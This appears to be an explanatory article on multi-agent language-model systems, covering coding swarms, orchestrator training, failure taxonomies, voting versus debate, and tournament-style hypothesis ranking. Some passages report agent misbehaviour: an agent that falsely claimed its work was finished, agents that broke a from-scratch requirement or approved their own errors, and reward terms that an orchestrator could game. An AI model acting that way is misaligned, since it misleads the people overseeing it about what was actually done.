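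An earlier design had one agent plan, start workers, review and merge code, and decide when to stop. That agent paused at random, did the workers' jobs itself and reported that it had finished when it had not. Another design had an integrator that inspected every change before it entered the repository, but it became a bottleneck when there were hundreds of workers.

The hierarchy's test project was a web browser, FastRender. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) reports that about 2,000 agents were working at the peak, with some 300 on each machine. They ran for about a week without human help and produced over a million lines of code. Lin says they used trillions of tokens but gives no price. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, but the average must have been much lower, since Willison counts fewer than 30,000 in total.

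Few of those commits conflicted, because the planners divided the project into parts that rarely involved the same files. Cursor had earlier required every commit to be perfect, but then a single typo could stop the whole system, and many agents would rush to fix it and get in each other's way. Once Cursor allowed small errors, other agents soon corrected them and the error rate stayed roughly constant. Lin recommends a final clean-up before release.

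The browser could load Wikipedia and CNN, a little slowly. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, did not work, and one agent had switched it off while others were still building support for it. Although the browser was supposed to be written from scratch, agents had borrowed existing code for some of the page layout. One had also added a ready-made JavaScript engine to avoid waiting for the other agents. Lin attributes the borrowing to instructions that never ruled it out. Cursor's chief executive said the browser "kind of works", Fortune (2026) reported.

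### Training an orchestrator

Anthropic and Cursor improved their orchestrators mostly by rewriting prompts. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, instead used reinforcement learning to train its model Kimi K2.5 to divide work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a reward scores each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The resulting "agent swarm" can have up to 100 subagents and take 1,500 steps, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). A later version, K2.6, can run hundreds of subagents.

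Deciding which subagents deserve the reward is difficult. Suppose five subagents search for information and the final answer is wrong. A reward based on the joint result would punish all five, even though four of them may have done excellent work. If the answer were correct, it would reward even a subagent that contributed nothing. Another method is to run the task again without a particular subagent and see how much worse the result is, but this soon takes a lot of computation and can mislead. If two subagents found the same decisive document, removing either one would change nothing, so both would look useless.

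Moonshot avoids most of this problem by training only the orchestrator. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report, explains that the subagents are fixed earlier versions of the model. Training treats their reports as part of the environment, much like web search results. The orchestrator learns what to delegate to subagents of a given quality, but the subagents don't learn from the group's successes or failures.

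The reward for solution y to task x has three terms:

r(x, y) = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

The last term, r_perf, measures the quality of the result. With this term alone, the orchestrator could end up doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse, and never learn that delegation might help. So r_parallel rewards it for creating subagents. The orchestrator could then earn rewards by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that subagents complete. During training, Moonshot gradually reduces the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, leaving only r_perf.

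Moonshot also limits the time a task may take, which it measures in critical steps. For each stage of the work, it adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t))

If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, and they need 10, 10 and 40 steps, the stage takes 41 critical steps. If the orchestrator divides the same 60 steps of work equally, the stage takes 21. Adding subagents shortens the stage only if the longest part gets shorter.

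On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts from the web, the swarm scored 79.0% against 72.7% for the same model alone, and it reached a given score three to four and a half times as fast. On BrowseComp, which tests searches for hard-to-find information, it scored 78.4% against 60.6%, but this comparison overstates the swarm's advantage. A single agent that discarded its history when it ran out of room scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm, so simple memory management was enough to get most of the improvement.

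The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* calls Moonshot's K2.5 the best-documented industrial case of a trained orchestrator, but Moonshot has not published enough for others to repeat the training.

### Bug hunters and game developers

Anthropic has compared work that divides easily with work that does not. In one easily divided task, 45 agents shared a forum while looking for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and one agent's mistake did not spoil another's search. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on each. Running Claude Mythos Preview, the agents on the forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that searched separately, each in a place the researchers assigned, found 21 using 6.5 million.

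About half of the flaws the group found were outside the areas where the separate agents had to look. Within those areas, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw, so the group's advantage came largely from its freedom to search wherever flaws seemed most common. The group's members also built their own tools and began to specialise.

In the second experiment, published with the first in August 2026, the agents had to build on each other's code. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to make an open-world, text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group had a forum and a repository. Anthropic tried five models and three sets of instructions. In one set, it told the agents to form teams and work together. In another, it specified the teams, such as programming, artistic direction and play-testing. In the last, it made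 one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

Anthropic measured how well the agents combined their work in two ways. The first was the fraction of pull requests (proposals to add a set of changes to the main version of the program) that were merged by the end. The second was code sharing, which measures how much of an agent's files other agents wrote. Each agent's score is the average proportion written by others, weighted by the agent's own share of each file. If p is that share, the score is Σp(1 − p)/Σp. An agent that wrote all of one file and 20% of another scores 0.16/1.2, or about 0.13, while an agent that wrote 20% of both scores 0.8. Anthropic reports the score of the median agent in each group.

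In groups of 80, agents running the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, changed the same files and opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively, but left most of them unmerged, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely by each keeping to their own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the newest model, both shared files and merged their changes. The instructions given to the agents made little difference.

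Every game was bad. They ran at speeds unsuited to people, players could not make sense of the screen, and learning to play was very hard. Sonnet 5's agents worked together better, but their game was still bad, so a high rate of merging shows only that the parts fit together. The compiler's agents could use tests to tell whether they were making progress, and the browser's agents had written standards and pictures of how pages should look, but no such test exists for whether a game is fun. Anthropic thinks the games were bad because models have poor taste in games and still need a person to direct them.

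These agents shared a goal, unlike others that Anthropic gave contradictory orders, but their similarity still caused trouble. In an early version of the experiment, 30 copies of one model started at the same moment, and 18 of them each created a branch, or separate line of development, named "mvp-game-loop". Identical agents with the same information tend to pick the same task, so a group without a planner needs locks or some other way to tell its members apart.

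### Fourteen ways to fail

Cemri and Pan made the best-known list of what goes wrong in such groups. They identified 14 kinds of failure in the records of seven systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. They then used a language model, which they had checked against human annotators, to label more than 1,600 runs. The percentages below are shares of all the failures the model found.

| Group | Failure | What happens | Share |
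|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task | An agent breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role | An agent does another's job | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps | An agent redoes finished work | 15.7% |
| | Losing history | An agent forgets recent events | 2.8% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | The work goes on after the goal is met | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Conversation reset | A discussion starts again for no reason | 2.2% |
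| | Not asking | An agent guesses when instructions are unclear | 6.8% |
| | Derailment | The work drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | An agent keeps a useful fact to itself | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring input | An agent disregards what another told it | 1.9% |
| | Mismatch of reasoning and action | An agent does something other than what it had reasoned | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Stopping too early | The work ends before the goal is met | 6.2% |
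| | Missing or partial checks | Errors pass because nobody looked properly | 8.2% |
| | Wrong checks | An agent checks the result and approves an error | 9.1% |

Many failures could go in more than one row. In one run, a supervisor agent tried to log in to a service with the wrong kind of username, while a second agent knew the right kind but didn't mention it. The second agent withheld information, but the supervisor also failed to ask. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models acting as judges often disagree about the cause of a failure even when they have the same answer and the same definitions, so the broad pattern in the table is more reliable than a difference of one or two points.

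The table probably also undercounts cases where agents withhold or ignore information. These make up less than 3% of the failures, yet most models did worse than chance in Anthropic's hidden-profile test, which depends on agents mentioning and accepting private facts. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs of groups that discussed their answers. Most of the failures came from how the group reached agreement or failed to correct itself, and many appeared only after agents had first read each other's answers.

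Nobody seems to have repeated the original study with the models of late 2026, so judging what has improved means combining different kinds of evidence. The merged pull requests in Anthropic's game experiment show that better models have reduced some coordination failures. Better models also seem to fail in fewer ways at once. When Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) and researchers at IBM applied the list to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems, they found 2.6 kinds of failure per run with Google's Gemini-3-Flash and 5.3 with the weaker GPT-OSS-120B. With the weaker model, one small reasoning error often led to a series of others.

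Some failures depend more on the design than on the model. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that repeated steps, lost history and conversation resets, which make up a fifth of all failures in the table, can only happen when agents share a process. The paper's own list of failures for agents that belong to different owners and keep separate records includes no equivalents. Those agents have new problems instead, because each has private information and answers to a different person.

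Wrong checks have been the most persistent error. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found them in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful runs by Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest of the three models. The figures were 83% and 43% for Moonshot's Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B.

Cemri and colleagues therefore advise developers not to let a model declare its own success. The harness should require outside evidence, such as an alarm that has stopped, and ordinary code should determine when the work ends. Carlini likewise spent most of his effort on tests, because agents with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. He once broke into companies' software for a living to find its weaknesses, and he worries that people will see the tests pass and release programs nobody has examined.

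## Reaching a joint answer by voting and debate

A test suite can show which agent's program works. Many questions, such as what illness a patient has, can't be checked this way, so a society of agents needs another way to choose among its members' answers. In majority voting, the agents answer separately and the most frequent answer wins. In multi-agent debate, they also read one another's answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds. Debate uses many more tokens, so it is only worth using if it produces better answers than a vote.

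### The arithmetic of majority voting

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick three or four agents out of five. The group is right about 68% of the time. With eleven agents the figure is 75%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. The French mathematician Condorcet worked this out for human assemblies in 1785. But if each agent is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding more agents lowers that figure further.

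When there are more than two possible answers, a large group can vote correctly even if most of its members are wrong, as long as each agent is more likely to pick the right answer than any other. For example, if each agent picks the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, a large group will nearly always choose correctly. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that the vote is right with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²), provided that N is greater than K/Δ². Here K is the number of possible answers, N is the number of agents, and Δ is the difference between an agent's probability of picking the right answer and its probability of picking the most likely wrong one. In the example, K is 4 and Δ is 0.2, so the guarantee applies only to groups of more than 100 agents. For a group of five, it is more useful to calculate the probability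 exactly.

All of this assumes independent errors, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistake on the same question. If a model always gives the same answer to a given question and gets 60% of a test right, five copies will agree on every question and their vote will still score 60%. Voting helps only on questions where the copies' answers vary, so researchers also estimate a group's effective team size, the number of independent agents it is equivalent to.

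Voting also works only if a program can tell which answers match. Five agents may all write "595", but they will almost never write identical summaries of a news article.

### Debate as an algorithm

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the standard procedure, which they based partly on Minsky's book:

1. The harness sends the question to several agents, and each answers alone.
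2. It shows every agent the others' latest answers, including their reasoning, and asks for an updated answer.
3. It repeats the second step for a chosen number of rounds.

If the agents still disagree, the harness can take the most common final answer. Later studies, such as *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), include this vote in their definition of debate.

In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Two agents must work out the total number of gems. The first answers 225, and the second correctly answers 595. After reading the second agent's solution, the first accepts that there are 140 rubies, but it miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. One round later, it agrees on 595. Du and colleagues also saw debates in which every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still reached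 the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have done.

With three copies of ChatGPT, debate scored 81.8% on arithmetic, compared with 69% for a majority vote and 67% for a single agent. On school mathematics problems, debate scored 85%, voting 81% and a single agent 77%, but the margins of error for debate and voting overlapped. The debaters also wrote at least twice as many answers as the voters. Debate beat a single agent on tests of factual knowledge, but Du and colleagues did not report voting results for those tests.

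They found the agents rather agreeable. A prompt that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

### Counting the votes before the debate

Debates often end in a vote, so when a group does better than one agent, the vote alone may be the reason. Choi and colleagues checked this by counting the votes before the agents read anything from each other. They used five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on seven sets of questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when every agent read all the others' responses.

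| Questions | One agent | Debate (two rounds) | Voting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 |
| School mathematics | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 |
| Completing a passage | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Common sense | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful or harmless reply | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 |
| Average | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |

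This had the highest average score of nine forms of debate, but voting scored three points higher. Longer debates did worse, averaging 70.5% after five rounds.

Voting's lead, however, comes entirely from the two kinds of mathematics problem. On the other five sets, debate is ahead by an average of 1.3 points. That difference is too small to mean much, because the paper reports two scores for the same debate on formal logic, 55.6% and 52.4%. The evidence for voting is stronger with a second small model, Llama3.1-8B. With that model, voting beat the same form of debate on five of the seven sets and averaged 72.4%, against 69.9% for the best-scoring debate.

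The arithmetic scores also look strange. Another version of the debate, in which a central agent read the other agents' answers and wrote the updated one, scored 43%, about half the score of a single agent working alone. The small model may have handled the longer prompts poorly. If so, part of voting's lead has little to do with the merits of discussion.

The method used to extract agents' final answers can change whether voting or debate scores higher. Choi and colleagues told each agent to put its final answer in curly brackets so that a program could find it easily. When they used Du and colleagues' extraction method instead, the score for voting on school mathematics dropped from 94% to 67% and the score for debate from 88.7% to 75.3%, so debate appeared better. Some of debate's original advantage may therefore have come from answers that were easier to extract.

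### Why debate may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model in which a debating agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. If an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, it gives the right answer with probability 3/5. Each time it hears an answer, it adds one to that answer's count.

Suppose this agent hears five answers from agents with the same counts. On average, three of the five are right, so its new belief is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), which is still 0.6. In general, if the agent's belief in the right answer is p, its counts add up to A, and it hears n answers, then its expected new belief is (pA + pn)/(A + n) = p. The agent's belief is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

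Any one debate can still go well or badly, depending on how many right answers the agents happen to give:

| Right answers among the five | Chance | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 |

The beliefs in the last column, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.6. But in this model, debate slightly lowers the accuracy of a later vote. If the five agents now vote on new answers, their majority is right 66.7% of the time, compared with 68.3% before the debate. Their beliefs moved together because they all heard the same five answers. A shared move from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers the majority's chance of being right by 18 percentage points, while a move from 0.6 to 0.7 raises it by only 15.

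Real agents follow the model only roughly. As the model predicts, the average accuracy of Choi and colleagues' individual Qwen agents hardly changed from round to round on most sets of questions. But on formal logic it fell from 49% in the first round to 40% in the fifth. On arithmetic it was 54% in the first round and about 49% afterwards, both far below the 81% an agent scored alone. The model also predicts that agents will give mixed answers indefinitely, whereas Du and colleagues' debaters almost always ended up agreeing.

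### When discussion can help

The model's agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. An agent that found the mistake in the treasure-chest calculation would have grounds to trust one answer over the other, but the counts don't record this. The theorem also requires that an agent hear from others whose average belief equals its own. This is true of identical agents that all read one another, but can fail if each reads only its neighbours or some know more than others. For mixed agents that all read one another and hold their beliefs equally firmly, Choi and colleagues show that the group's overall belief is still a martingale, even if individual members gain or lose.

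A round of debate makes a group more accurate only if more agents switch from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Let p be the share of agents that are right before the round, c the chance that a wrong agent corrects itself, and s the chance that the others mislead a right one. The share that is right after the round is p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c, which is higher than p only if (1 − p)c is greater than ps. With c at 30% and s at 10%, a group that starts 60% right rises to 66%, but one that starts 80% right falls to 78%. A more accurate group has more right agents to mislead and fewer wrong ones to correct, so its agents need to be much better at recognising a good argument for debate to help.

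To see how much debate could improve, Choi and colleagues ran debates in which any agent that gave the right answer had to keep it. After five rounds, these debates scored 68% on formal logic, compared with 50% for ordinary debate. This method requires knowing the answer in advance, so it can't be used in practice. It also exaggerates the value of good arguments, because an agent that guessed again each round and stopped once it was right would improve without hearing any arguments. Two more practical versions encouraged agents to keep or adopt the majority's answer. After two rounds, both averaged 76%, better than ordinary debate but just below a simple vote.

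*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that, under certain conditions, debate gives a better result than the first vote. In their model, an agent's answer depends on a hidden concept, roughly the way it understands the problem, and the other agents' messages can change which concept it uses. The two proofs are compatible because they assume different things about what an agent learns from a message.

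Agents need discussion when they have different information. In Anthropic's hidden-profile task, each agent's own facts favour the wrong option, so a vote without discussion would tend to fail however many agents took part. By contrast, Choi and colleagues' agents all had the same question and the same knowledge, so the only new thing they could tell each other was how they had reasoned.

If someone can check the answers, a society needs only one agent to be right, not a majority or a consensus. Among five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time, at least one is right about 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵), and a perfect check would find the right answer. If the judge is imperfect, agents can instead compare candidate answers in pairs, as in a tournament.

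### Stronger and mixed models

Debate might work better with stronger agents, which may be better at judging arguments, or with agents built on different models, which may make different mistakes. The evidence so far suggests small gains from both. When Choi and colleagues repeated two of their tests with a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, voting scored 94.3% on school mathematics and the best debate scored 94%, while the two methods tied on passage completion. With three copies of GPT-4, the best debate was within about a point of voting on all four sets of questions they tried.

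*L-MAD* (2026), which compares ways of reaching a decision in legal reasoning, found a clearer effect of model size. With models of about 30 billion parameters or more, groups that had to negotiate a conclusion generally did better than groups that voted. Voting was significantly better with 8-billion-parameter models, because agents often adopted the first or most common line of reasoning even when it was badly flawed. This fits the formula above, since the larger models were better at finding errors in each other's arguments.

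Giving identical models different roles has had mixed results. Choi and colleagues gave agents roles such as doctor and psychologist to answer medical questions. Debate scored up to 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for voting, a difference of five questions out of 272. On school mathematics, where the roles included mathematician, lawyer and economist, voting scored at least four percentage points higher than debate.

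Groups that mix different models also have much room to improve. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) recorded 1,754 debates among three agents built on models from different companies, including the 2024 model GPT-4o-mini. After two rounds, the majority was right in 74.3% of them. In another 10%, the majority was wrong but a minority had the right answer, so a method that always recognised those cases would have scored 84.3%. *HCP-MAD* (2026) tried to achieve some of this gain with a vote that gives extra weight to agents with more valuable insights. On difficult science questions, a debate followed by this vote scored 54.0%, compared with 52.5% for a simple vote among independent agents. These scores are consistent with a standard test of 198 questions, on which the gap would be three answers.

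Most of these models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the results may understate what debate can now do. They also set a standard that new methods should meet. According to *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debate among identical agents often fails to beat voting when both methods have the same budget. A developer with a budget of ten answers should therefore compare a debate that uses all ten with a vote among ten agents, not five.

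### Monarchies and democracies

A society can also let one leader decide. Zhuge and colleagues compared such a monarchy with a democracy on two tasks, and each did better on one of them.

The first task was to answer multiple-choice questions about photographs. Three models that could read images worked with two language models, an organiser and a leader. The organiser broke the question into smaller ones, put them to the three image readers and used their replies to think of the next question. After ten rounds it summarised the exchange, and the leader chose an answer from the summary alone. This monarchy scored 67.4%, while the best single model in the comparison, which had special training for the task, scored 60.3%. In the democracy, which did worse than the monarchy, the image readers could also see one another's answers, switch to one they preferred and vote.

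Zhuge and colleagues suspect that the image readers understood language too poorly to help decide the answer. In one example that supports this, the photograph showed an aeroplane and the question was in which century people had invented such things. Asked for the year of the first powered flight, one image reader answered "1903" and another "By the first mate". The organiser had enough general knowledge to recognise the second reply as nonsense and could discard it, but in a vote that reply would have counted as much as the first.

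The second task was to find a particular moment, such as when a cook adds salt, in a long video filmed by a camera on a person's head. Four copies of ChatGPT each received a different part of a written narration and discussed where the moment was. In the monarchy, a fifth copy, the editor, summarised the discussion and gave the answer. In the democracy, the four debaters voted. The democracy did better than the monarchy, and both did far better than a single agent, which did no better than random guessing.

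These results suggest that a leader is useful if it can judge the answers better than the members who gave them, as the language models could with the photographs. The editor was the same model as the debaters and had not read the narration, so it had no such advantage and could lose details in its summary. Still, two comparisons with models from 2023 are weak evidence. In the photograph task, switching to democracy also changed who could read whose answers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of voting. Zhuge and colleagues call for tests of other voting systems and think the result for videos might change with the number of debaters.

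Voters may also misrepresent their preferences. If seven agents choose among three designs, and three vote for A, two for B and two for C, A wins. But if the two supporters of C prefer B to A, they can get a better result by voting for B. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that with three or more options, any voting rule that could elect each of them will sometimes let a voter gain by misrepresenting their preferences, unless one voter decides everything. This matters when agents' prompts give them different goals, but not when they all want the correct answer.

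### A debate inside one model

Kim, Lai and colleagues looked for debate inside single models. They collected the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B wrote out for 8,262 problems and compared it with answers from related models that had not learned to reason at length. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro counted four features of conversation: questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and attempts to reconcile them.

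The reasoning models' texts were much more like conversations. The share that contained questions and answers was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for its counterpart, and 46 points higher for QwQ-32B, after the researchers adjusted for text length. More of these features appeared on harder problems. In one task, DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite a sentence about throwing hatred into a fire. The judge identified seven perspectives in its reasoning, including one that kept suggesting new wordings and one that objected when a suggestion changed the meaning.

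Kim, Lai and colleagues intervened inside a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to test whether conversation improves reasoning or merely accompanies it. They used a tool that separates a model's activations into thousands of features and found one that was active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. They strengthened this feature while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8% when they strengthened the feature and fell to 23.8% when they suppressed it.

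The effect is large, but its cause is less clear. The stronger feature also made the model check its results and go back and try other approaches more often, which helps in a game of trial and error whether or not the text resembles a conversation. Other conversational features, chosen at random, helped much less, raising accuracy about four points more than random features unrelated to conversation.

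The researchers also trained small models by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. A 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen began to question and contradict itself more often as its accuracy improved. Kim, Lai and colleagues then prepared some models with examples of several characters solving problems together, and others with examples of a single voice solving the same problems. After 40 training steps, the Qwen model prepared with dialogues was right 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the one prepared with a single voice. For a small Llama model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. This is probably their best evidence that a conversational form helps a model learn, although a Qwen model with no such preparation eventually caught up.

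None of this shows that the model contains several minds, or even several distinct voices, since one person writing alone can also write "But wait, that can't be right." Kim, Lai and colleagues tested their judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers were close. But every debate had at least two speakers, so they did not test whether the judge would mistake one person arguing with themselves for a group. The researchers take no side on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion.

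*DialogueReason* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes QwQ-32B, one of Kim, Lai and colleagues' two examples, as reasoning in monologue. Shu and colleagues see its frequent use of "Wait" as a sign that it loses its thread, where Kim, Lai and colleagues would see a conflict of perspectives. When Shu and colleagues gave it ten competition mathematics problems in one prompt, its accuracy was 27%, compared with 74% when it had one problem at a time. They then trained it to reason as a dialogue between separate characters, and it did better on such combined questions. Both papers favour dialogue, but they disagree about whether the original model already used it.

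Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, looked for the characters in the model's activations. They defined eight roles, such as planner, explorer and verifier. For each role, they found a direction in the activations by comparing responses to a prompt that encouraged it with responses to one that discouraged it. They then tracked how strongly each role was present as four models reasoned. The role most visible in the text often differed from the strongest one in the activations. In two of the four models, always guessing the most common roles matched the text better than the activations did. The role directions helped predict whether an answer would be right, but they did not clearly outperform eight random directions.

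These findings weaken the idea that a model switches between separate inner characters, but they do not refute Kim, Lai and colleagues, who describe perspectives with personalities and fields of expertise as well as jobs. Herrmann and colleagues also found that their eight directions overlapped so much that they amounted to between two and four independent ones. They stress that "persona" is only their name for a pattern of activity and that such a pattern is not evidence of separate identities.

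Inner voices cannot vote independently, because they share one model and each continues a text that contains everything the earlier ones wrote. An early mistake can therefore influence all the later ones. To get separate votes, a developer has to run the model several times from the beginning.

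## Competition and selection among agents

Voting and debate are ways to choose among the answers that agents give. Competition can also change what agents make next, because losers may have to revise their work, be replaced by variants of the winner or go out of business. The results depend heavily on how well whatever picks the winner can tell good work from bad.

### A maker against a judge

The simplest contest has one maker and one judge. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the University of Montreal built such a contest from two neural networks and called it a generative adversarial network (GAN). The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into a picture, G(z). The discriminator, D, examines a picture x and returns D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is a real photograph and not the generator's work. Training repeats three steps:

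1. The generator makes a batch of pictures.
2. The discriminator receives these pictures mixed with real photographs, and training adjusts it to tell them apart better.
3. The generator makes another batch, and training adjusts it so that the discriminator rates its pictures as more likely to be real.

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the contest as a single formula:

min_G max_D V(D, G) = E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

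V is the discriminator's score. E stands for an average, taken over real photographs in the first term and random inputs in the second. The discriminator is trained to maximize V and the generator to minimize it. If the discriminator gives real photographs a 0.9 probability of being real and generated ones 0.2, V is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until the discriminator gives its pictures 0.6, V falls to about −1.02.

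For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p_real(x)/(p_real(x) + p_G(x)), where p_real(x) and p_G(x) measure how common picture x is among the photographs and in the generator's output. It gives 0.75 to a picture that is three times as common among the photographs as in the generator's output. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, against this discriminator, the generator does best by matching the photographs' distribution exactly. The best discriminator then outputs 0.5 for every picture, and V is −log 4, about −1.39.

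In practice, a generator may produce little besides a few kinds of picture that fool the discriminator, a failure researchers call mode collapse. GANs produced the most realistic artificial faces of the late 2010s, but most image generators now use diffusion, which removes noise from a picture step by step and needs no opposing network. The idea of setting two networks against each other is older than GANs, and Zhuge and colleagues trace it to Schmidhuber's early pairs of networks. In these pairs, one network chose actions and earned a reward whenever the other predicted the results wrongly, which encouraged it to try actions with surprising results.

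A GAN's discriminator has an advantage over most other judges because it can compare the work with real examples and keeps learning as the generator improves.

### Ratings from pairwise contests

No collection of correct examples exists for new scientific hypotheses, and a model asked to score one out of ten has little to compare it with. It may find it easier to say which of two hypotheses is better. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players, turns many such comparisons into a ranking. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

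E_A = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A favourite rated 1,300 has an expected score of 0.64 against an opponent rated 1,200. After the match, A's rating changes by K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is the actual score and K determines how fast ratings move. With K = 32, the favourite gains 11.5 points by winning and its opponent loses as many. An upset moves 20.5 points the other way, leaving the two at 1,279.5 and 1,220.5. If the favourite really does win 64% of such matches, the gains and losses cancel out over time.

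The system saves work because it doesn't have to compare every pair of hypotheses, and a hundred hypotheses would make 4,950 pairs. But the ratings are only relative. Even the best of a hundred bad ideas will get a high rating, so a tournament can't show whether any of the ideas is good.

### Google's AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist runs a tournament of this kind among research hypotheses. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a group of specialised agents, all running Gemini 2.0, and a supervisor that decides which of them should work next. A scientist first states a goal, such as finding existing drugs that might treat a certain cancer. The agents then work in a loop:

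1. The generation agent reads the literature, simulates debates among experts and proposes hypotheses.
2. The reflection agent reviews the proposals, discards the clearly flawed ones and checks the others against published work.
3. The ranking agent enters each new hypothesis in the tournament with a rating of 1,200 and compares pairs. It decides matches between leading hypotheses through a debate of several turns, and the others through a cheaper single comparison.
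4. The evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or deliberately departing from the leaders. It never overwrites an old hypothesis, so a bad revision cannot displace a good original without beating it.
5. The meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep coming up and adds them to the other agents' prompts.

The last step lets the group improve without retraining. Suppose 90% of reviews include the concern that a proposed drug for a nerve disease might not pass from the blood into the brain. The meta-review agent then uses its note to instruct the reflection agent to check this every time.

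Gottweis and colleagues tracked the ratings over 203 research goals and found that later hypotheses were rated higher than earlier ones, with no sign of levelling off. But the judge was another agent running the same model, and the researchers note that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth. Human experts ranked the co-scientist's output against that of three single models on 11 goals. It came first, but only narrowly, with an average rank of 2.36. The average across four competitors is always 2.5 if there are no ties. The experts rated its ideas 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

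The researchers also tested the agents separately. The reflection agent rated the novelty of already published ideas at 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and at 2.38 with one. On a standard set of hard science questions, the evolution agent raised precision from 70.9% to 75.4%. The meta-review agent barely changed the accuracy of reviews on those questions, though it helped more on the researchers' own set. In these tests, search improved the judging more than advice passed between agents did.

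The strongest evidence comes from the laboratory. Oncologists chose five drugs from the co-scientist's 30 top-ranked candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells. One, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with heavily treated patients, and the co-scientist suggested using it earlier in the disease. The researchers then asked for candidates with no earlier evidence. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while non-cancerous control cells needed 180 nanomolar. Two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, concentrations that would also have harmed the control cells.

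In another test, the co-scientist took two days to propose how certain pieces of DNA that carry resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. Its top-ranked hypothesis, that they use the tails of different viruses, matched what a research group had discovered but not yet published. These results are impressive for a few hours of an expert's time, but they do not show that higher-rated proposals are more likely to succeed in the laboratory, because experts selected the drugs for testing and nobody tested a sample of low-ranked ones for comparison.

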